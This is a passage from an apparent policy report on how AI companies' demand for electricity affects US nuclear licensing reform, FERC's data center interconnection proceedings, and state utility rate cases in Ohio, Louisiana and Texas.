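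Other provisions require the NRC to cut staff, though it may add people to license new reactors. It must also shrink the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, to the legal minimum. Once construction is under way, the NRC must meet a stringent threshold before it can demand design changes.

### What the NRC has changed so far

Trump gave the NRC nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish them. The agency reorganized itself in February but did not issue the largest proposal until July 1. That proposal runs to 553 pages and covers everything from choosing a site to decommissioning, according to POWER's *Executive Order 14300*. In September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the overhaul would continue "well into next year" (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

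The first major rule under the order came in October and lets companies applying for a commercial license rely on tests that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has already overseen. Trump had wanted the NRC to look "solely" at new risks in such cases. But under the final rule, applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and explain how the commercial plant differs from the one the government tested, according to the agency.

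In November the NRC narrowed the safety committee's work to important safety issues and "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. It used a direct final rule, a shortcut that agencies reserve for changes they expect nobody to oppose. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The rule should help whoever builds the second or third plant of a given design, since the committee would have fewer new features to examine. For the Xe-100, that would probably be Amazon's partners.

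The agency has also approved reactors faster, and did so before most of the new rules existed. It granted TVA's permit for Clinch River in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. The Texas permit in November was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Amazon has no stake in the Texas plant, but its own projects use the same design and will benefit from the NRC's work on it.

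### Safety and independence

Congress created the NRC in 1974 to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, because the Atomic Energy Commission had done both. Trump's order restores some of the promotional role by requiring the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security when it decides on a license. Supporters of the order can cite the 2024 ADVANCE Act, in which Congress told the agency not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. But a regulator can obey that law by working efficiently, without counting a plant's economic value in its favor.

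The White House also has more control over the agency than it used to. The order requires the NRC to write its rules with the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. A separate February 2025 order put independent agencies' rules under White House review. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had acted without cause.

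It is harder to say whether these changes make reactors less safe. The concern is their combined effect. A reviewer with a deadline and a capped budget has less time to find a mistake, the expert committee may not look at the application, and the NRC will find it harder to order a correction once construction has begun. More therefore depends on the first review, which matters especially for new designs because their safety claims rest on tests and models, with little or no commercial operating experience. Lyman's complaint about the restarts, that regulators are not setting the right standard, would apply more strongly here.

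Trump's answer is that delay also does harm, because people keep breathing pollution from other power plants when a reactor isn't built, and that a long review does not necessarily find more problems than a short one. Clinch River partly supports this. NRC staff completed a full safety evaluation and found that the application met every requirement, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). However, the NRC had already issued an early permit for the site in 2019, and the reactor is a boiling-water type, which the agency knows well. TVA still needs an operating license.

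The Clinch River permit weakens the case for rewriting so many rules, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission met the 18-month target almost entirely under the old ones. Licensing is also not the industry's only problem. X-energy attributes Vogtle's delays and cost partly to the difficulty of building a reactor for the first time, which a faster permit would not have removed.

### Who wanted the changes

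In March 2025, two months before Trump's order, Amazon, Google and Meta joined Dow and other large energy users in a pledge to support at least tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. The pledge is poor evidence that the companies shaped the order, because supporting that goal does not mean asking for a particular licensing rule.

The timing suggests that the reactor industry and its allies in Washington had already set the direction. The Energy Department chose X-energy for $1.2 billion in support in December 2020, nearly four years before Amazon invested in the company, and the ADVANCE Act became law in July 2024, three months before Amazon's deal. Reactor companies also have close ties to the government. X-energy's chief executive, Clay Sell, is a former deputy energy secretary, and the company tells investors that its leaders have experience at the Energy Department and the NRC.

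AI companies probably made the nuclear industry's case more persuasive by giving the industry wealthy customers and a reason for urgency that politicians of both parties could repeat. But their orders are small compared with the government's goals. Amazon's whole 5-gigawatt target is less than 2% of the 300 gigawatts that Trump wants to add by 2050.

The two groups also overlap. Amazon owns part of X-energy, so it benefits when X-energy gets a faster review, whether or not Amazon asked for one. Amazon's own lobbying reports would not show what X-energy asked for.

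Trump's order treats AI only as a customer for electricity and does not mention AI safety rules, so it is not a case of bundling. The reactor deals come closest to the sunk commitments channel, but the link is weaker than at Crane. Amazon can still leave both projects and lose only its development money and perhaps some of the value of its X-energy shares. A signed contract in Indiana would change that. If the plant cost as much per megawatt as Vogtle, where each new reactor produces about 1,100 megawatts, it would cost about $14 billion to build. Amazon's commitment would then be about as large as the $14.5 billion estimated above for Microsoft's 20 years at Crane.

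## Amazon, FERC and the rules for connecting data centers

Amazon's largest firm nuclear purchase comes from Susquehanna, a plant in northeastern Pennsylvania that was already running. Its two reactors together produce about 2,500 megawatts. The plant's main owner, Talen Energy, developed a data center campus next door and sold it to Amazon in 2024. Talen planned the campus around co-location, in which a data center takes electricity directly from a neighboring plant instead of over the public grid.

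### The dispute over Susquehanna

The plant's connection agreement with PJM already allowed it to supply 300 megawatts directly to the campus. In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to approve an amendment raising that to 480 megawatts. Two utility companies, Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), protested. They estimated that the arrangement could shift as much as $140 million a year in costs to other customers.

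The two sides disagreed about whether a data center uses the grid when it draws no power from it. Talen argued that it does not, because protective equipment would disconnect the data center if the reactors stopped, so PJM would never have to supply it and nobody would have to build lines for it. Amazon would also avoid waiting several years for those lines.

The utilities answered that the data center would still depend on the grid to keep voltage and frequency steady, and that other customers would pay for those services while Amazon did not. They also argued that direct supply would take power the region already relied on, which somebody would have to replace.

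A cost shift of $140 million a year is about $2 for each of the 65 million people in PJM's region. But PJM expects data centers to add 30 gigawatts to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030. If they all made similar deals, and if the utilities' estimate covers the full 480 megawatts, the shift would be nearly $9 billion a year, or about $135 a person. That is an upper bound, since few data centers can be built next to a power plant.

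On November 1, 2024, FERC rejected the amendment by two votes to one. Mark Christie and Lindsay See found that PJM had not shown why this plant needed terms different from those in PJM's standard agreement. They left open the wider question of what co-located data centers should pay. The chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented and warned that the rejection could harm reliability and national security.

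In June 2025 Amazon signed a new contract with Talen for up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042. That is most of the plant's output and four times the amount FERC had refused. The power travels over the grid, so Amazon pays for transmission as other customers do, which is what the utilities had argued for.

### FERC's co-location order

FERC opened an investigation of PJM's tariff in February 2025, and on December 18 its five members, including See, voted unanimously to order PJM to write rules for co-location. Christie and Phillips had left by then. PJM had asked FERC to wait for a wider proceeding on large customers, according to ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules*. The order was a win for independent power producers, the companies that own plants like Susquehanna and sell into the market.

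Under FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), a co-located data center's supplier must choose among three kinds of transmission service. It can take ordinary network service, which PJM may interrupt until the necessary upgrades are complete. It can draw grid power only when the grid has spare capacity, or it can reserve a fixed amount. For example, a 500-megawatt data center that gets most of its power from the plant next door might reserve and pay for 100 megawatts rather than all 500.

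FERC gave each side part of what it wanted. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, FERC found that every co-located data center must pay for two grid services because it benefits from them even when it draws no power from the grid. These are regulation, the constant small adjustments that keep supply equal to demand, and black start, the ability to restart power plants after a blackout. The finding supported Exelon and AEP's argument that the data center uses the grid. But a data center that limits how much power it draws from the grid can avoid paying for full network service, which preserves much of the financial attraction of co-location.

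PJM filed its proposed terms in February 2026. In June FERC answered requests to reconsider the order and told PJM to revise its tariff further, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

### The Energy Secretary's proposal

Most data centers are not beside a power plant. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked a rarely used legal power to direct FERC to consider national rules for connecting any new customer above 20 megawatts to the transmission system. He asked for final action by April 30, 2026.

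Wright set out 14 principles. Large customers would pay the full cost of the network upgrades they caused. Those that agreed to curtailment, meaning cuts in their supply when the grid was short of power, would get a faster study, perhaps within 60 days. Where possible, grid operators would study a data center and its power plant together, based on how much power the pair wanted to send to the grid or take from it. A 500-megawatt data center with a 600-megawatt plant might ask only for the right to send out 100 megawatts.

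The plan raised the question of where the Federal Power Act divides federal authority over transmission from state authority over retail service. FERC already sets the rules for connecting power plants to transmission lines, and Wright argued that connecting a large customer to the same lines also falls under federal authority. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents state commissions, replied that FERC had never claimed that authority because the law does not grant it, Utility Dive reported. Christie, now out of office, called the proposal "one of the biggest federal power grabs" he had seen in 21 years as a regulator.

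The North Carolina commission's public staff, who represent consumers, said that even if FERC could order a utility to connect a data center, only the state could give the data center a right to buy retail power. Georgia's commission expected nearly 10 gigawatts of new large customers and said it could approve them faster than a federal process would. It had already required customers above 100 megawatts to cover their cost of service, according to New Project Media's *State regulators fire initial salvos against FERC rulemaking over large-load interconnection*.

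### What the companies and their opponents asked for

The proceeding, docket RM26-4-000, drew more than 3,500 pages of comments. The table summarizes the main requests and their status as of early December 2026. It is based mostly on Latitude Media's *What's in FERC's large load interconnection docket* and on filings in the docket. A dash means that neither source gives a clear position on that subject.

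| Party | Federal or state control | Speed | Curtailment | Cost | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal "national interest" status above 250 MW | Mandatory fast track for those projects | Priority for flexible data centers | Charges based on the grid power a customer reserves | No national fast track |
| Google | — | 90-day study for data centers paired with nearby plants | A limit on the number of cuts | Same as OpenAI, plus long contracts and minimum payments | FERC sought rules for nearby plants; PJM proposed a one-year study |
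| Microsoft | Cooperation between the two | Standard studies that cover plant and data center together | — | Pay for upgrades first, get the money back over time | PJM proposed joint studies; repayment unsettled |
| Amazon | Respect for existing boundaries | A clear, efficient process | — | — | States kept their main powers; process still in draft |
| Meta | Guidance and perhaps minimum standards | A 75 MW threshold | No fast lane reserved for customers that accept cuts | — | No uniform rule; FERC suggested 50 MW |
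| Data Center Coalition (trade group) | Historic balance of federal and state roles | A more uniform process that spares existing deals | — | — | FERC told PJM to limit disruption to existing deals |
| Utilities | State control of retail connections | Separate studies of plant and data center | Only with proven safeguards | Upgrades paid through general rates, with a return for the utility | Cost rules unsettled |
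| State regulators | State control | Existing state processes | — | States set retail rates | Kept retail sales and siting; FERC claimed the transmission studies |
| Consumer advocates (PA, DE, IL) | Federal minimum standards that states may exceed | Faster studies only for customers that accept enforceable cuts | No limit on cuts; new data centers first | Data centers pay 100% of upgrades | FERC sought a standard cost agreement, without the 100% rule |

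Anthropic is missing because Latitude Media, which went through the other developers' filings, mentioned none from it.

OpenAI was the outlier among the developers. CSIS's *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?* grouped technology companies together as supporters of a stronger federal role, but Latitude Media's more detailed account shows that Amazon, Meta and the trade group took care not to endorse one. This may be because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have spent years negotiating with utilities and states, and a new federal process could disrupt the arrangements they have built up. OpenAI entered the business late and wanted very large sites quickly, so it may have had less to lose from a change of rules.

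The parties also disagreed about costs. Utilities opposed letting data centers pay directly for upgrades, because a utility earns no return on a line that its customer has bought. Microsoft was willing to pay upfront if the money was later refunded. Consumer advocates objected that any refund would shift part of the cost back onto other customers. Steelmakers worried that a rule designed for technology companies would be too expensive for a new mill.

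OpenAI (2025) argued in its reply comments that connecting data centers faster would help the United States rebuild its industry and keep its lead over China. It said that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and described an "electron gap" between the two countries. It promised at least $175 million for regional infrastructure at one planned site. It also cited the Lawrence Berkeley finding that growth in demand has tended to lower retail prices. But it did not mention PJM, the region where the dispute over bills was sharpest and where capacity prices had risen 22% to a record that July.

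Google argued that both new and existing customers add to a power shortage, so requiring only new ones to bring their own supply would be discriminatory. It relied on a 2014 federal appeals court decision. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate and its partners in Delaware and Illinois answered that the court had assumed ordinary growth. In PJM, data centers account for 30 of the 32 gigawatts of expected growth, and the advocates wanted FERC to judge the data centers' combined effect instead of considering each one separately.

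Google's argument is sound on prices, since a megawatt saved by an existing customer is worth as much as one saved by a new customer, but that does not determine who should lose power first in an emergency. Households have paid into the capacity market for years and mostly have no backup supply, while large data centers usually have generators. The advocates therefore have a strong case for cutting power to new data centers first, though Meta pointed out that environmental permits can limit the use of those generators outside emergencies.

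### The six orders of June 2026

FERC missed Wright's April deadline. On June 18, 2026, it sent show-cause orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. Each operator had to justify its existing rules for large customers or explain what changes would fix them. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, covers four subjects:

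- how a utility applies for transmission service on behalf of a large customer, how PJM studies the request, and what the customer must do once it is running
- what the network upgrades cost, with a standard agreement to keep those costs from shifting to others
- new services for customers that can limit their use of the grid
- terms for power plants that serve a data center beside them or close by

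FERC suggested defining a large customer as a new customer with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. Wright and the consumer advocates had wanted a threshold of 20 megawatts, the investor-owned utilities' trade group had wanted 100, and PJM's transmission owners had wanted at least 200.

FERC claimed exclusive authority over the transmission service that a utility or other eligible buyer takes on a customer's behalf, including the studies used to determine which upgrades the customer needs. Wright had also proposed authority over the customer's physical connection, the claim that had most alarmed the states, but FERC did not adopt it. Troutman Energy Report explained that states still decide who may sell power to a data center, on what retail terms, and where the data center can be built. FERC did not rule on whether its authority went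 any further.

The orders apply only to regions with a grid operator that FERC regulates, so the Southeast and much of the West have no new federal rules. FERC left the national docket open for possible action elsewhere, according to the law firm White & Case. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted but had put the grid operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to find them.

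A month later, consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order did not settle who pays for network upgrades, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. They had a point, because an agreement that a data center will pay for its upgrades protects other customers only if someone has first decided which upgrades are its own. A new high-voltage line may serve a data center, a growing suburb and a dozen existing towns.

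Microsoft also took a dispute to FERC, over the terms of service for data centers it plans in Wisconsin, Utility Dive reported. Such disputes once usually went to state commissions, but the largest developers can now also take them to FERC, even without a national rule.

### PJM's rejected plan and the November filings

PJM had a separate plan for a shortage of power plants. In August 2025 it proposed that new data centers without their own supply accept being cut off when power ran short, but it dropped the idea after its members strongly criticized it. Its revised plan let new data centers connect without bringing new supply if they agreed to be cut off first.

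On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of that plan because it intruded on state authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reported that only two small pieces survived.

The ruling was a mixed result for the AI companies. FERC's concern about discrimination resembled an argument Google had made a year earlier, though the independent power producers' trade group had made it too. But OpenAI had wanted flexible data centers to connect sooner, and PJM's plan offered a way to do that. The states had the most reason to be pleased, because FERC held a grid operator to the same boundary they had defended against Wright.

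FERC had also frozen PJM's emergency auction for new power plants about ten days earlier. PJM had first aimed to buy 6,800 megawatts because it expected data centers to need it. Analysts quoted in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) said the target could fall to as little as 630 megawatts after utilities cut their forecasts of large customers.

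Forecasts like these give developers influence that leaves little trace in the docket. A developer that asks several utilities for power at once but intends to build only one data center can raise all of their forecasts. PJM then plans to buy plants for customers that may never come. In October the Energy Department urged the grid operator to track whether projects open, shrink or disappear, so that PJM could charge the cost of new plants to the customers responsible.

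The grid operators answered the June orders on November 16, after FERC had extended the deadline. PJM proposed to study requests from data centers and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A year is much longer than Google's 90 days or Wright's 60, which applied only to certain projects, but much shorter than the waits of up to seven years in some regions. Other operators focused on flexible customers, data centers that bring their own supply, and making upgrade costs public. FERC had not ruled on the proposals by early December.

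### How much the companies influenced the outcome

The failure to get a national rule was a defeat for Wright and OpenAI, but not much of one for Amazon or Meta, which had asked FERC to respect the states' role or to avoid a uniform rule. Counting only the failed proposals would therefore understate the companies' success. Hacker and Pierson's method, which compares what passed with what business would accept, gives a better picture. Most of the large developers could accept FERC's result, and so could many state regulators.

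The companies came closest to succeeding with technical requests, such as joint studies and protection for existing contracts. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, since few voters follow those subjects. The federal fast lane, which set Washington against the states and raised the question of household bills, made no progress.

But influence is only one explanation. Wright's own principles included joint studies, and both utilities and data centers wanted FERC to leave existing contracts alone. FERC also credited another grid operator, the Southwest Power Pool, with developing new ways to connect large customers and nearby plants. The commissioners had a legal reason to be cautious about jurisdiction, because a broad claim of federal power would have gone straight to court and might have left data centers without settled rules for years.

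FERC's agenda is stronger evidence of the companies' power. The commission accepted the "urgent need" for reform because data centers were arriving so quickly, and it ordered the grid operators to defend their rules or propose changes. The companies' demand for electricity would have brought this about even without their lawyers. Lindblom would call this structural power, although it got the companies a hearing and did not decide the result. Disagreements among the developers also weakened them, since FERC could cite one technology company against another.

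Of the six channels to AI safety rules, only sunk commitments is clearly present in this record. Talen expected the 2025 Susquehanna contract to bring in about $18 billion, more than the $14.5 billion estimated above for Microsoft's purchases from Crane. A long slowdown in AI would hurt Amazon more than it would have before the contract, though Amazon could use much of the power for ordinary cloud computing.

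Exchange would be hard to arrange at FERC, which has no authority over AI safety and so no safety rule to offer. The docket is weak evidence of crowding out because it occupied utility regulators, who do not write AI safety laws. FERC and the states did impose conditions on data centers, as in the reverse channel, but those conditions concerned the grid and its costs.

It is harder to judge whether the same people work on electricity policy and AI safety rules. OpenAI's reply comments do not mention AI safety rules, and its director of industrial compute for energy and manufacturing signed them, so they give no sign that one team handled both subjects. The argument could still carry over, because if delay in connecting a data center means losing ground to China, so does delay in releasing a model. Once a company has persuaded officials of the first claim, they will find the second easier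 to believe.

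## State rate cases in Ohio, Louisiana and Texas

FERC left retail prices and the approval of new plants to the states, so state utility commissions still set most of the terms on which data centers get power. In July 2025, Ohio's commission ruled against Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft on what large data centers must pay. A month later, Louisiana's commission approved three gas plants to serve a Meta data center. In September 2026, the Texas commission adopted rules for connecting large customers that were less strict than its first draft.

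### Ohio's two rival settlements

Most of Ohio's data centers are around Columbus, in the territory of AEP's utility AEP Ohio. The area has no power plants under PJM's control, so its electricity arrives over long-distance lines. In March 2023 AEP Ohio stopped taking new data center requests there while it studied how much more those lines could carry. More than 50 customers queued with requests totaling about 30,000 megawatts. The area's peak demand was about 4,000 megawatts, and the utility had already signed contracts that would add another 4,000 by 2030.

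AEP Ohio asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) in May 2024 for a separate data center tariff. It did not want to build lines for customers that never arrived and then charge its other customers for them. After seven meetings open to all parties, the parties split into two groups. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta's affiliate Sidecat signed one settlement on October 10, along with nine other parties, including manufacturers, cryptocurrency companies and Constellation. Two weeks later AEP Ohio signed another with the commission's staff, Walmart, an industrial group, a low-income group and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state office that represents households.

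The commission's order compares the two settlements in detail, and Walmart (2025) later attached the order to a filing in Florida. These are the main differences.

| Term | AEP Ohio's settlement (adopted) | Technology companies' settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | New data centers above 25 MW, counting a company's sites together | Any new customer above 50 MW at one site, if AEP Ohio proves that transmission there is short |
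| Capacity that counts in years 1 to 4 | 50%, 65%, 80%, 90% | 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% |
| Cap on the minimum payment | 85% of reserved capacity | 85%, 80% or 75%, lower for longer contracts |
| Contract after the first years of growth | 8 years | 8, 10 or 12 years |
| Capacity a customer may pass to another | Up to 25% | Up to 50% |

The largest disagreement was over who had to accept these terms. The companies said that any big customer could strain the lines, so a tariff for data centers alone was discriminatory. AEP Ohio replied that data centers were causing nearly all the growth, and that stricter terms for everyone could drive away factories, which bring more jobs than data centers do. It also said that requiring proof of a shortage was unworkable, because a problem in one part of the network can spread to the rest.

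The companies also cited their investments to the commission. Amazon said it had spent $10.3 billion in Ohio between 2015 and 2023 and planned to spend $7.8 billion more by 2030. Google said it had spent more than $6.7 billion since 2019. One Power, an energy company that had signed the companies' settlement, said data centers could easily locate outside AEP Ohio's territory. AEP Ohio answered that data centers would keep coming for its strong transmission lines, water, flat land and mild climate.

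The commissioners voted 5-0 to approve AEP Ohio's settlement on July 9, 2025, according to PUCO's *Minutes of the Commission Meeting* (2025). They found that both sides had bargained seriously and that the number of signatures did not matter, and so rejected the companies' argument that they spoke for most of the parties. The chair, Jenifer French, said the result protected other customers while letting data centers "continue to thrive within Ohio". The commission also told AEP Ohio to start connecting new data centers again as soon as possible (PUCO (2025)).

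The companies asked for a rehearing. The Data Center Coalition, their trade group, called the settlement a "knee-jerk" response and said AEP Ohio had produced no formal study showing that the tariff would make the right customers pay. The commission refused in September, finding "actual, material differences" in the service that data centers need (Evans, 2025, *Ohio regulators turn down appeal, OK utility's data center billing plan*).

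### What the minimum payment costs

Ohio's minimum payment applies to the monthly charge that large customers pay for each kilowatt of demand, which is separate from their energy charges. According to press accounts, these customers must pay for at least 85% of their reserved capacity for up to 12 years, made up of as many as four years of growth and eight years at full size.

The exact formula is a little gentler on smaller data centers. A customer that reserves 100 megawatts pays for at least 15 of the first 25, 85% of the next 50, and all of the last 25:

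15 + (0.85 × 50) + 25 = 82.5 MW

The 85% cap lowers the result only for customers that reserve more than about 117 megawatts. Suppose the 100-megawatt customer uses only 40 megawatts and the charge is an illustrative $10 per kilowatt per month.

| Basis | Megawatts billed | Monthly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 40 | $400,000 |
| Earlier tariff, 65% minimum | 65 | $650,000 |
| Companies' settlement, longest contract | 75 | $750,000 |
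| Companies' settlement, shorter contracts | 78.75 | $787,500 |
| Adopted tariff | 82.5 | $825,000 |
| Flat 85% | 85 | $850,000 |

The customer pays $425,000 a month, or $5.1 million a year, for capacity it does not use. The earlier minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys, and the companies had accepted most of the increase from that level. In this example, their settlement would have saved the customer at most $75,000 a month compared with the tariff the commission adopted.

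The minimum is a small cost for a frontier AI developer. For a 460-megawatt site, the size of the one in Anthropic's reported West Virginia deal, it would be $47 million a year at the same price, or $375 million over eight years. That is less than 1% of the deal's value. The companies probably cared more about the precedent, because the tariff was the first of its kind and other states could copy it.

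A developer without a strong credit rating must provide a guarantee from its parent company or put up half of its minimum charges as security. For 100 megawatts at the example price, the security is about $40 million. This requirement is much harder to meet for a developer with no tenant and little money. Developers can no longer hold places in several utilities' queues at almost no cost.

After AEP Ohio began asking for commitments, developers signed for only 5,642 of the 30,000 megawatts they had requested, a drop of 81%, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. AEP Ohio says the tariff is working. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which had joined the technology companies' settlement through its energy group, says the 30,000-megawatt figure was speculative and counted some projects more than once.

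Both could be right, since a minimum payment is supposed to drive out requests that were never serious. The manufacturers' point weakens AEP Ohio's case for the tariff, because the commission relied on the 30,000 megawatts when it found an urgent need to act. Even so, the utility expects about 18,000 megawatts of projects by 2035, including earlier contracts, compared with a combined customer peak of 8,000 to 10,500 megawatts in recent years.

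The manufacturers appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court in November 2025, arguing that the tariff discriminates against heavy users of electricity (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff*, 2025). AEP said it was confused that they would attack a ruling that protects their own members from data centers' costs. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel filed a brief supporting the commission in March 2026 (Scioto Post, 2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

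The technology companies lost the vote but still benefited, because AEP Ohio could connect new data centers again and companies sure of their plans had far fewer competitors for the capacity.

### Louisiana's gas plants for Meta

In October 2024 Entergy Louisiana asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve three gas plants and new power lines for a single customer, Meta. Meta planned to spend at least $10 billion on a data center in Richland Parish, a poor rural area in the state's northeast. The plants would produce 754 megawatts each, or 2,262 in total. Tomich (2025), in *Louisiana bets big on Meta, approving major gas power expansion*, put their cost at more than $3 billion.

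Meta's contract with Entergy lasts 15 years, but plants of this type commonly run for 30 or more. If customers paid off the $3 billion cost evenly over 30 years, about $1.5 billion would remain when the contract ended. Under the settlement, the plants serve all of Entergy's customers, and the company may recover what it prudently spends on them. The other customers would have to cover the remainder unless Meta renews or pays more than its 15-year share.

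Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, told the commissioners that Meta was unlikely to abandon such a large investment. If it did, he said, the state would have plants that Meta had paid for and that could replace older ones. His argument depends on how much Meta pays in the first 15 years and on whether Louisiana will need 2,262 megawatts around 2041. The contract that sets out Meta's payments is confidential.

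The commission never approved that contract. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) states that approving the plants did not mean approving Meta's service agreement or any of its terms. Entergy filed part of the settlement papers under seal, saying that disclosure could harm the company and its customers. Opponents who signed confidentiality agreements could read the sealed parts but not discuss them in public. Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan said his office had received "dozens, hundreds" of emails about the deal, many asking why it was not more open, The Lens reported.

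The opponents and the commission's staff sent Entergy more than 1,400 requests for information and could cross-examine its witnesses at a three-day hearing in July 2025. But Meta was not a party to the case, and the joint motion lists no testimony from it, so nobody could ask a Meta executive under oath how long the company expected to need the plants or whether it would have built elsewhere without them.

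The commission's staff could have been the strongest check on Entergy's figures. Its consultant filed testimony in the spring, but the staff settled with Entergy on July 2. Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy group had joined the settlement by July 11, four days before the hearing began. The main holdouts were the Louisiana consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, the Union of Concerned Scientists and a group of large industrial customers.

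The parties that settled won concessions. Entergy must report on construction every quarter and submit its spending to a later review. It may run the coal-fired unit Nelson 6 only when its power is worth the cost, with exceptions for reliability and fuel contracts. The Sierra Club probably wanted this clause. In return, Entergy did not have to seek competing bids. It wanted to skip bidding to save time, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

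The commission took the case directly, without waiting for a judge's recommendation, and decided it on August 20, two months earlier than planned. Entergy and its allies had argued in the joint motion that this would show Meta, "and others like it", that Louisiana could "act at the new speed of business". They were explicitly asking the commission to use its procedure to attract investors, whereas Lindblom thought officials would want to please investors without being asked.

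The Louisiana Public Service Commission voted 4-1 to approve Entergy's plan to power a Meta data center with gas. Foster Campbell, whose district includes north Louisiana, made the motion and said the region needed stimulus and jobs, according to the commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025). Davante Lewis voted no after asking why Entergy had not sought bids to find out whether gas was the cheapest option. In *Louisiana Regulators Rush Approval of Entergy, Meta Gas-Powered Data Center Plan* (2025), the Alliance for Affordable Energy said the commission had rushed.

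### Texas and the threat to leave the grid

Texas has the longest queue of connection requests of the three states. By August 2026 developers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand, several times the most the state's grid has ever supplied at once. The queue prompted Governor Greg Abbott's pause and audit that month.

In March, the Public Utility Commission of Texas proposed connection rules that included a nonrefundable fee and deadlines for the steps toward receiving power. On September 18, it adopted the rules without the fee and with more time for each step (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

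Both changes suit data center developers, which is only weak evidence that AI companies brought them about. Oil producers, chemical plants and other customers large enough to fall under the rules would also want to avoid the fee. Commissioners may also have thought that the governor's audit made a fee less necessary, since either could remove speculative projects from the queue.

Without the fee, those projects may be harder to weed out. If the same share of requests survived as in Ohio, the Texas queue would shrink to about 89 gigawatts, still about as much as the whole grid supplies on its busiest days. The comparison is rough because the Ohio tariff required far more than a fee.

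Developers in Texas can also build their own power plants. Amazon is developing a data center in West Texas that would run on 7.6 gigawatts of gas power without a grid connection, the research firm CleanView reported in August. Microsoft and Chevron are developing another of about 2 gigawatts, 30 miles away. Together, the two projects would have more than four times the generating capacity of Entergy's plants for Meta. Pomerantz (2026) noted in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* that many such projects are speculative and will never be built.

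A threat to leave the grid can work as a bargaining tool even if nobody carries it out. Suppose a new data center would pay the utility described earlier, which sells 20 terawatt-hours a year, $500 million a year and cost $300 million to serve. The other $200 million would lower everyone else's bills by 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, so officials who expect that kind of customer have a reason to offer better terms to keep it. If the data center would cost $600 million to serve, the other customers would be $100 million a year better off without it, and its threat to leave would give it no bargaining power.

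If a data center leaves the grid but not the state, the state keeps the construction jobs and property taxes, along with the pollution from the data center's power plant. The utility loses the most, because it has fewer lines and plants to earn a return on. A threat to leave the grid should therefore matter more to a utility than to a governor.

A developer that leaves the grid faces other problems. The most efficient gas turbines are scarce, so some developers plan to use engines designed for short periods of high demand and run them around the clock. xAI did this at its Colossus data center near Memphis, where it burned gas in turbines without permits while it waited for a grid connection. The pollution fell hardest on mostly Black neighborhoods, according to Pomerantz. The case showed officials that an AI company would go ahead without the utility, but xAI's continued pursuit of a grid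 connection suggests that it did not see the turbines as a permanent substitute.

Abbott's pause made private power more attractive because a data center that stays off the grid does not have to wait for the audit. There is no public sign that Amazon or Microsoft used its project to pressure the Texas commission. They may simply want power sooner than the grid can provide it.

### The utilities' interest in data center growth

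Pomerantz works at the Energy and Policy Institute, a group that investigates utilities. He thinks utilities will resist reform at least as much as the AI companies do, and argues that they control access to the grid and oppose changes that threaten their profits. He wants states to offer faster connections to data centers that pay in ways that lower other customers' bills.

The Ohio case supports his argument about control. AEP Ohio was able to stop taking requests for more than two years, and the Data Center Coalition complained to the commission that this had weakened its members' position in the settlement talks. A company that wants power at a particular site can ask only one utility, and a utility with 30,000 megawatts of requests can do without some of those customers.

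AEP also profits from the tariff. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) quoted AEP telling investors that higher peak demand and "contractual minimums" were raising its revenue. The manufacturers' expert had testified that the tariff could add billions of dollars to customers' costs. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, called the ruling a "short-term win for the utility" that would leave households paying for infrastructure in *Data Center Tariff Undermines Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026).

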